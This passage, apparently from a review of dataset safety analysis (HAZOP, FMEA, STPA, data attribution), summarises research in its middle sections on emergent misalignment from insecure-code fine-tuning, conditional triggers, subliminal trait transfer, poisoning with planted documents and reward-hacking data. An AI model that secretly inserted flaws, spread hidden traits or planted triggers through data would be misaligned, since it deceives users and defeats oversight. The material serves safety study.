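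The row about doctors' suspicions is the most informative. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order extra tests, and the record of those tests then helps predict sepsis. A model that relies on such records cannot give a warning before the doctor becomes suspicious. A general list of data defects might include leakage, but recognising this case requires knowing when the warning is needed.

The control diagram shows a data collection team, a hospital database manager and a data processing team. From four control actions, Rismani and colleagues derived nine unsafe ones, such as applying unsuitable inclusion criteria or putting a baby in the wrong group. A HAZOP could find most of these with the guidewords "wrong" or "other than". Rismani and colleagues also looked beyond the unsafe actions to their causes. The team may not have asked physicians what data it needed, or may have lacked proper inspection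 and summary statistics. If a team has only "mislabelled" on its worksheet, it might correct the labels but repeat the mistake in the next dataset because it still has not spoken to the physicians.

The diagram leaves out the physicians, even though failing to consult them is one of the causes. Another cause, poor data balancing, largely repeats the unsafe action it is supposed to explain, which is balancing the dataset improperly. Qi and colleagues' HAZOP worksheet had the same circularity in its entry on data cleaning, so using a more elaborate method than HAZOP does not prevent it.

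### Dataset documentation

Documentation records what a dataset contains and how people made it. The best-known format is the datasheet, a standard set of questions that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed for dataset creators to answer. The questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, preprocessing, intended uses and maintenance. For example, creators state whether any information is missing and whether they know of errors or duplicates.

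A datasheet could state that a pedestrian dataset contains no wheelchair users without anyone asking whether the car would brake for one. A dataset's creators can report only the faults they know about. But documentation supplies facts that the other methods need. Rismani and colleagues took the six filtering steps for both of their analyses from a public data card (a short description of a dataset) for Google's Parti model. Without that card, they would have had little public information about how such filters work.

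### The 2025 review of driving datasets

In their review of dataset safety, Abbaspour and colleagues match four of these methods to the stages of a dataset's development.

| Method | Requirements | Design | Implementation | Main strength | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Yes | Yes | — | Finds a broad range of hazards | Takes a lot of work |
| Fault tree | — | Yes | Yes | Shows cause and effect, and can quantify risk | Needs a known hazard |
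| FMEA | — | Yes | Yes | Gives detailed, prioritised actions | Can miss interactions |
| STPA | Yes | Yes | — | Finds hazards that arise from interactions | Needs expertise and produces many scenarios |

They recommend combining all four methods, which is sensible, but they did not compare them on the same dataset. Their worked example tests written data requirements and uses none of the four. The boundaries between stages are debatable. For example, guidewords also suit many of the processing steps in implementation.

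### Does any method find more defects?

No controlled experiment seems to have counted the data defects each method finds. The closest comparison is *Beyond the ML Model*, in which FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. The equal totals are weak evidence about which method is better. Combining six filters with three standard ways to fail already gives 18 failure modes, so the FMEA total mostly reflects the number of combinations. The same lead analyst carried out both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other. Nobody checked either list against faults in a real dataset.

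Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA on systems other than data pipelines. They divided 21 students into three groups, and each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance).

| Method | Average share of all safety requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
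|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |

STPA took the longest but produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they measure how much of the combined output came from each method, not the fraction of a known set of hazards that it found. Each method had only three group reports. The experiment did not include HAZOP or training data, so it cannot show how guidewords would perform on a dataset.

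Guiochet offers some evidence from a HAZOP of a robot that helps patients stand and walk. A preliminary workshop with robotics experts identified six hazards. One trained analyst using HAZOP found all six and ten more, but had to consider 1,208 deviations. The last 215, from a diagram of the robot's operating modes, added no new hazards. The analyst may have found more hazards than the workshop partly because of the extra work and the detailed diagrams of the robot's tasks.

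To compare the methods fairly, researchers would plant known defects in a data pipeline and give it to many separate teams. Suppose there are 20 defects, teams find an average of 10 with one method and 13 with another, and the standard deviation between teams is 3. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 17 teams per method. Case studies can show that a method is workable and give examples of what it finds, but they cannot show what it misses unless someone knows which defects are there.

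### The case for and against guidewords

The strongest argument for guidewords is that a team can use them before any data exists. The team can apply "less" to "night-time pedestrians" as soon as someone has written a design intent, when adding night drives to the schedule is still easy. FMEA needs a list of processing steps, and a datasheet mostly describes existing data. Automated validation can check millions of records, but only once they exist. STPA can start just as early as HAZOP if the team knows who will do what.

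It is less clear that guideword analysis takes little effort. Guiochet reports that each of three robot studies took less than half a person-month. A team of five would spend almost 17 person-hours on the 40 questions for SMIRK. The lead analyst of *Beyond the ML Model* spent 10 to 12 hours on each FMEA or STPA, not counting the interviews and workshops beforehand. These studies differ too much to show which method takes the least effort.

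The results of a guideword analysis also depend heavily on the team, as the 2020 HAZOP that missed overload showed. Other methods share this weakness. *From Silos to Systems*, by Rismani and colleagues, acknowledges that analysts' values and assumptions affect an STPA, and suggests having several analysts compare their lists.

Comparing lists can also give a rough estimate of how many defects everyone missed. Suppose two teams study the same pedestrian data separately and find 20 and 15 defects, with 10 in common. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all defects, the total is 20 ÷ (2/3), or 30. The teams found 25 different defects between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that each team is equally likely to find a defect whether or not the other team found it. But both teams will tend to overlook the same obscure defects,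 such as the reflective vests in the staged night scenes, so more than five probably remain.

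## Does a given data defect lead to a predictable model hazard?

A guideword analysis assumes that a team can work out the effect of each deviation. When a refinery pump fails, an engineer can predict the result from physics. The effect column of a data worksheet would be equally dependable only if the link between data defects and model hazards had three properties.

Consistency means that the same defect leads to the same hazard whenever someone trains a model on the data. Without it, the team can only list what might happen. Distinctness means that different defects lead to hazards that someone can tell apart, so the team can choose a test or safeguard for each one. Additivity means that two defects together do as much harm as the sum of their separate effects. If m₀ is the miss rate without defects, m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates with one defect each, and m₁₂ is the miss rate with both,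 then:

m₁₂ − m₀ = (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₀)

Without additivity, two defects that look harmless in separate rows can be dangerous together.

Much of the evidence comes from language models, because researchers have deliberately altered these models' training data and measured a wide range of behaviour. These experiments show how the three properties can fail, but not how often they fail for a pedestrian detector.

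### The same data, fifty models

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. Both depend on the seed, a number that starts the random number generator. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, heavily altered copies, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

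| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but the spread of their scores on pixelated ones was more than 20 times as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of such models would score between 15% and 24% on pixelated images. An analyst could therefore have predicted a large fall in accuracy but not its exact size. Choosing the model with the best score on ordinary photographs would not have helped, because those scores had little or no correlation with the scores on altered images.

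D'Amour and colleagues call a training process "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but differ elsewhere. Average accuracy may not show these differences. On ObjectNet, the 50 models had nearly the same accuracy, but on average two of them gave different answers for 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. In some of these cases both answers were wrong, but two pedestrian detectors with the same miss rate at night could still miss different people.

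The same thing happened in a system meant for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only a random starting point. The training data contained no images from one type of camera, the deviation "no" applied to coverage. The models' AUC varied more on that camera than on the standard test set, and a statistical test indicated that the smaller number of images did not explain the difference. The calibration of two models that the researchers compared was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the unfamiliar one.

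A gap in the data can also affect two parts of one system differently. SMIRK's development data contained no construction workers, and its anomaly detector wrongly rejected far more images of a construction worker than its pedestrian detector missed.

One training run is weak evidence about what a defect does. If one seed in five produces a detector that fails in a particular condition, three runs have a 51% chance (0.8³) of producing none. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%, and the team still needs test images of the condition to notice the failure.

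### Insecure code and unrelated behaviour

A data defect can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and received an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

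Betley and colleagues named this effect "emergent misalignment". The rate depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions. A HAZOP team that applied "wrong" to the code would probably have written only "the model produces insecure code" in the effect column.

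The original study also included two comparison datasets, neither of which produced broad misalignment. One had secure code. The other had the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intention explained the difference, since hiding a flaw from a user suggests malice and supplying one to a teacher does not. On this evidence, the effect of a wrong answer depends on the request that comes with it, so an analyst could not predict the effect from the answers alone.

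Later work makes the contrast less clear. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational version. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. Nadaf found no sign of the original pattern in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model whose weights are public. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The effect of the same two datasets therefore depended on the model and the test.

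Diluting the bad data can hide the hazard instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when it was told to put its answers in a code template. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

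A pedestrian detector might have a similar hidden fault. If all the people without bounding boxes come from one multi-storey car park, the detector could learn to ignore people only in places that look like that car park, and a test on open streets would not reveal the problem.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Some data can change a model's behaviour even though nobody would find anything wrong by reading it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first showed this effect in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning". They instructed one language model, the "teacher", to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the model, the "student", on them. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before fine-tuning.

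The filtered numbers would pass any check of format or range, and a reviewer who read every record would find no mention of cats. The deviation is in the numbers' source. Subliminal learning also normally requires the teacher and student models to be closely related. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it occurs most consistently when both derive from the same model. The student does not always acquire exactly the teacher's trait; *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that training often makes a related trait more likely.

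Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect also depends on the LoRA rank, a training setting. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights and leaving the original weights unchanged, and the rank sets the size of that addition. The researchers generated numbers with a teacher model that had a preference for wolves, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B students on them at different ranks, and counted the answers that mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of answers mentioned them.

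| LoRA rank | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 256 | 22.0% |

The same kind of data made wolves much less popular at rank 2 and more than five times as popular at rank 32. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also nearly disappeared at rank 32, falling to 12.9%, when they tested the student without the standing instructions included in every training example. They found no effect for dolphins at any rank, or in another model, Llama 3.1.

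Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable way of passing on behaviour. This fragility makes it less worrying as a general danger, but it also makes its effects inconsistent. The effect depends on LoRA rank, which is not a property of the data, so a team that examined only the dataset could not tell whether to expect more wolves, fewer or no change. The team can at least make the source of generated data a parameter in the worksheet and note which model produced each record.

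### Different defects with the same symptom

Insecure code is one of several kinds of data that can cause broad misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists others, including bad medical advice and examples of "reward hacking", in which a model exploits the grading method to get a high score. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Someone who knew only that rate could not tell whether the training data contained insecure code, bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

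The worksheet by Qi and colleagues has the same problem, since it lists "low prediction accuracy" as the result of two different labelling faults. Both cases are difficult partly because the measurement is too coarse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately.

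Describing a hazard in more detail does not always distinguish between two possible defects. A shortage of night images would raise a pedestrian detector's miss rate at night, and so would missing boxes in those images. The two defects would differ only in how the detector responded to more data. Extra night images from the same annotators would help with a shortage but would not correct a consistent pattern of missing boxes.

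Nadaf investigated why such different data leads to the same behaviour. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical passages and told it that the speaker was either reckless or careful. The resulting changes in the model's internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

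These results suggest that different kinds of bad data strengthen something the model already contains. If so, the hazard also depends on the model's earlier training, which a worksheet for the fine-tuning data alone would miss. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely.

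### Combinations and dose

Label errors and rarity show how two tolerable defects can combine. Suppose that annotators leave out the boxes around 40% of clearly visible children at night, choosing them at random. With 1,000 such children in the dataset, about 600 have a box, so a detector that fires above a probability of 0.5 would still find similar children. A dataset with only 20 of these children, all correctly labelled, would also point the detector in the right direction. But if there are only 20 children and annotators omit 40% of the boxes, the chance that more than half of the children have no box is:

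Σ C(20, k) · 0.4ᵏ · 0.6²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.13, for k from 11 to 20

A detector that learned those proportions would treat similar children as background. This calculation describes a simplified detector, and a real one would also learn from adults and from children by day. It still shows why a team should check the size of each group before accepting a labelling error rate for the whole dataset. With 1,000 children, the same 40% error rate would have almost no chance of leaving most of them without boxes.

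Nadaf measured a different kind of interaction by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of concentrating it in one. This produced more broad misalignment than could be explained by merging the weight changes from models trained on single subjects, or by training on an equally varied mixture of harmless data. Four small defects can therefore do more harm together than their separate effects suggest.

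Increasing one defect does not always increase the harm in proportion, either. In the experiment with the code template, Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code from 20% to 90%, but GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose only from 22.3% to 25.0%. On a question that offered to grant the model one wish, the rate sometimes fell as the share of insecure code increased, and repeated training runs showed that this was not due to chance. The effect of the planted documents described earlier depended more on their number than on their share of the training data. A worksheet that records that more contamination causes more harm may therefore be wrong about both the size and the direction of the effect.

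### Toxic data that made a model easier to correct

A later training step can even reverse the effect of a defect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small language models, each with one billion parameters, on the same amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from toxic language while it writes, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a standard set of prompts, where lower is better.

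| Correction | Clean data only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without any correction, toxic data made the model more toxic, as a HAZOP team would expect. With every correction in the table, the model trained on toxic data was less toxic than the one trained without it. With strong steering, the model trained on toxic data had a toxicity score of 2.6. If the effects were additive, it would have scored about 28, because toxic data alone added 8.1 points and strong steering took 21.6 points off the clean model's score.

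Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the model trained with toxic data. But weak steering made that model less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, with almost no loss of general ability, so the benefit was not just a side effect of damaging the model. The benefit was largest at about 10% toxic data and shrank beyond that.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on more examples of toxic language represents toxicity more separately from other ideas, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing the rest. Their models were far smaller than current commercial ones, so 10% is not a recommendation for other datasets. But a team that removed every toxic document as a defect would have improved the uncorrected model and made the finished one worse. This supports Rismani and colleagues' argument that analysing training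 data in isolation can miss hazards that come from interactions with other parts of the system.

### Removing knowledge on purpose

Developers sometimes filter a subject out of the training data to prevent misuse. This tests whether the guideword "no" has a predictable effect. If it does, removing the subject should remove the corresponding ability.

In one careful test, removing training data had a mostly predictable effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The stricter of their two filters removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. They then tested the models on related but harmless knowledge by having them rate each possible answer to a question without seeing the alternatives. The filtered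 models did no better than chance, but performed as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also largely resisted relearning the material when trained further on about 300 million tokens of it.

The choice of test affected how complete the gap in the model's knowledge appeared. In the original multiple-choice benchmark, someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random. A model could therefore seem to know a subject that was absent from its data. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

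The filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering offers less protection in a product that can search the web. The researchers also added documents with deliberately false biology. This did not suppress the knowledge much, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the documents still taught them the subject's vocabulary.

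Hacking ability was harder to remove. The Chinese AI company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the practice tasks, while keeping general coding skills. In the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

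The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but most of the ability remained. This is probably because finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding code, and the model still had plenty of code to learn from. A specific fact about a virus is harder to work out from other material. The two models also differ greatly in size, and the filters may not have been equally thorough, so the comparison does not prove this explanation.

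Accidental gaps in pedestrian data are subject to the same uncertainty. A detector trained without any images of wheelchair users has still been trained on thousands of heads and shoulders. It may detect wheelchair users almost as often as other people, or it may depend so much on legs that it misses most of them. Knowing that the training data contains no wheelchair users is not enough to predict which will happen.

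### When the effect is predictable

An analyst can predict the effects of other defects with much more confidence. In Hawkins's road-sign example, a model cannot tell apart the wildlife warnings that the developer merged, whatever the seed or training method, because it has no separate outputs for them. A detector trained on boxes that all leave out the feet will draw boxes that are too short. Under the earlier formulas, random label errors at equal rates leave a threshold of 0.5 in the right place, while one-sided omissions make a detector miss borderline pedestrians.

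With these defects, unlike the examples of wheelchair users and unfamiliar cameras, the defective data determines what a well-trained model will do in the case that matters. D'Amour and colleagues make a similar distinction between "structural" failures, which they expect every identically trained model to share, and failures due to underspecification, which vary between models. In their notation, F* is the set of models that perform nearly as well as possible on data like the training data. An analyst can predict a mistake if every model in F* makes it. If the models behave differently, the outcome depends on things outside the data, such as the seed, the LoRA rank or what the model learned earlier.

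Some spurious cues lead to a predictable hazard because a model must use them to fit the data well, while others are optional. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show. If so, the ink carried extra information about the label, and a model could not make the best predictions on that data without using it. In the staged night scenes, if the people wearing reflective vests are clearly visible, a detector could fit the data perfectly by recognising vests, bodies or both. If the scenes are so dark that only the vests show up, any model that fits the data well will have learned to detect vests.

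A HAZOP team can therefore ask, for each row, whether two models could both fit the defective data but behave differently in the hazardous situation. The table applies this question to the pedestrian detector.

| Defect | Could two well-fitted models differ? | Entry in the effect column |
|---|---|---|
| The labels combine cyclists and pedestrians | No | Cannot tell cyclists from pedestrians |
| Every box leaves out the feet | Very little | Draws short boxes and overestimates distance |
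| Annotators omit 60% of clearly visible people at night | Very little, with enough data | Misses people at night at a threshold of 0.5 |
| No image shows a wheelchair user | Yes | Unknown until the team tests several trained models |
| Clearly visible people at night all wear vests | Yes | May miss people without vests |
| No image comes from the new camera | Yes | Probably less accurate, by an unknown amount |

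The fine-tuning experiments belong with the rows marked "yes". Examples of insecure code do not determine how a model should answer a question about dictators, so the answer depends on how the model generalises. Large language models are especially prone to this problem because users can ask them about almost anything, and any fine-tuning dataset covers only a small part of what users might ask.

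The question requires judgement, and a team can get it wrong. The condition "enough data" also matters, as the example of the 20 children showed. But the answer helps the team decide which defects to investigate with training runs. The team can record the effect of the short boxes immediately and correct the labelling rule. For wheelchair users, it needs to train the detector with several seeds and test each version on real images of them. Adding correctly labelled wheelchair users to the training data, in a wide enough range of scenes, would also narrow the possible outcomes, because a detector could no longer fit the data well while missing them.

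## Can a model's failure be traced back to a defect in its data?

After an incident, a team has to reason backward from a failure to its cause. Suppose the car hits a woman in a dark coat at night, and the recording shows that the detector never drew a box around her. The team now has to add an entry to the hazard log, a running record of a system's known hazards and their causes. The worksheet lists several possible causes, such as too few night images, missing boxes in the labels, or staged scenes in which everyone wore a reflective vest. Researchers use the term "data attribution" for finding the training data responsible for a model's output.

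### Retraining without the suspected data

The most direct method is to change the data and train again:

1. Choose a measure of the failure, such as the probability of "pedestrian" that the detector gives to the woman in the recording.
2. Train several models on the original data with different seeds.
3. Remove or correct the suspected records and train the same number of models.
4. After a removal, also train models without an equal number of random records, to see how much of the change comes from having less data.
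5. Compare the averages.

If the probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, and correcting the missing boxes raises the average by 0.1, the team needs about 17 models per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The effect of a single record can be too small to measure. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a network on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, then trained it for two more passes without removing any images. The loss (the penalty for errors) on one test image fell by 0.679, which could hide the effect of removing one training image. They suggest removing groups of examples instead.

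Removing data can also have side effects. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one language model on Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that supported particular facts. Accuracy on 3,221 facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model lost 261 facts but gained others. For example, removing "Warsaw" could help a model name Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw no longer competed as an answer. A team that removes suspect data should therefore repeat all its tests, not only the test for the original failure.

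For large models, even one extra training run may not be feasible. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls retraining from scratch intractable in most practical settings and uses it to check only four test samples.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing one training example without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. If a team removes training example z, the loss on the failed case changes by approximately:

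(1/n) · g(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(z)

- n is the number of training examples.
- g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. It lists how fast that loss rises as each of the model's weights increases, so it describes how z pulls on the weights.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how firmly the training data holds the weights in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of z into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it.
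- g(test) is the gradient of the loss on the failed case. The superscript ᵀ means that the formula multiplies this list by the movement of the weights, item by item, and adds up the results.

A positive answer means that z helped, because removing it would increase the loss. A negative answer means that z did harm.

For example, a model might have a single weight w, which is the walking speed it predicts for everyone. The training speeds are 4, 4, 4, 4 and a wrongly recorded 9 km/h, so training sets w to their average, 5. If the loss is half the squared error, each gradient is w minus the recorded speed, and H is 1. For a test pedestrian who walks at 3 km/h, g(test) is 2, and for the wrong record, g(z) is −4. The formula predicts that removing the wrong record will change the test loss by (1/5) × 2 × (−4) = −1.6. Retraining without that record moves w to 4 and the test loss from 2 to 0.5,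 a change of −1.5.

The formula assumes that removing z changes the model only slightly, that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and that the loss is shaped like a single smooth bowl. Neural networks usually violate the last two assumptions. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a network with 2,616 weights. Basu and colleagues then tried larger networks. The table gives the correlations for the test image with the highest loss, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

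| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 weights | 0.95 | Not tested |
| LeNet, 44,000 weights | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. The results also depended on the test image and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. Without weight decay, the correlation for the small network fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Some of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the retraining. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) describe the reason for the fragility as unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. A pedestrian detector is likely to be closer in size to ResNet-50 than to the small network, so a high influence score is a reason to look at an image but not proof that the image caused the failure.

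### Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC

Another approach is to learn from experience how the choice of training data affects the output. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on many random halves of a dataset. For each network, they recorded the margin on a test image, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a formula that predicts the margin from the list of training images:

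predicted margin = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ · sᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the chosen half and 0 if not, and θᵢ is image i's credit. The predicted effect of removing a group of images is the sum of their credits.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 images, which was feasible only because each network took 17 seconds to train. The formula's predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the average results of real training. For deliberately chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, which are closer to what an investigation would remove, the correlation was 0.96.

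The formulas also showed that a correct answer can depend on a small number of training images. For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer specific training images was enough to make the networks wrong on average. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 specific training images was enough. An investigator who sampled the training data at random would probably see none of these images.

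Few teams could train a full-size detector thousands of times. TRAK, a 2023 method by some of the same researchers, estimates the credits from compressed gradients of a few trained models. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compared TRAK with two other methods. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian for large networks, while their own method, also called MAGIC, works back through every training step to calculate the influence function exactly. They repeatedly removed a random 1% of the data, retrained, and measured how well each method predicted the ranking of the resulting losses.

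| Model | MAGIC | TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | About 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model | 0.97 | No better than guessing |

MAGIC predicts how a particular model would have turned out with different data, given the same starting weights and data order. Datamodels predict the average over many seeds. A hazard log needs both predictions, because MAGIC's is needed to explain the accident and the datamodels' is needed to judge whether the next version will fail in the same way.

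MAGIC is accurate, but each failed case takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so 100 cases would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. The method needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and its predictions get worse as the share of data removed grows towards 20%. The team must also be able to replay the original training run exactly, which is possible only if someone saved its settings.

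### Attribution in language models

Sindlinger and colleagues used their retrained models to test whether influence functions find the right text. They chose questions that a model answered correctly only when the relevant sentences were in its training data, then examined the ten sentences with the highest influence. For one grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars", up to 86% of these sentences contained the pattern. For words such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while a simple word search scored 100%. For facts, the best result was 35%. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. The study used one seed and models far smaller than current commercial ones.

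Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document supported each fact, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. For EK-FAC, the share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions reduced TRAK's result to almost zero.

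Part of the explanation is the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct word. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. Once the model gives the correct word a probability of 99%, the factor is 0.01, and the document it learned the word from gets almost no credit. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points across their tests, depending on the method.

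The correction also helped when they tested it on an existing set of facts. Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining lowered accuracy on those facts by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the corrected one. They still advise caution in high-stakes uses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) similarly cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the real effect of filtering or reweighting data.

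A systematic data defect is one that many records repeat. If annotators failed to label hundreds of people in dark coats and the detector learned the pattern confidently, these methods could have the same difficulty finding the images responsible.

### Credit for one image and credit for a proportion

Removing one record at a time can miss a defect. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, 250 planted documents were enough to change a model's behaviour. If a dataset contained 500 such documents, removing one would leave 499, and the behaviour would probably remain. Each document would appear to have almost no effect, even though the 500 together cause the behaviour.

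Missing examples are even harder to trace, because they cannot receive a score. Koh and Liang created such a case with hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients. The data included 24 children, three of whom had returned to hospital soon after discharge. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, and a model trained on the remaining records wrongly predicted the outcome for many children in the test set. For one of these errors, influence functions estimated that each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

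The method identified the right group, but the four records were correct. The defect was that the other 20 were missing, which an investigator had to infer. Deleting the four would have made the shortage worse. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that have influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

A wrong proportion is a defect of the whole dataset, not of any single image. A team can estimate the effect of a small change in the share of night images by comparing the average influence of night and day images. A large change moves the weights too far for the influence formula to be accurate. Koh and Liang left the effect of whole subpopulations as an open question. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) improved the estimates for groups by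 adding a term, but showed this only for linear models.

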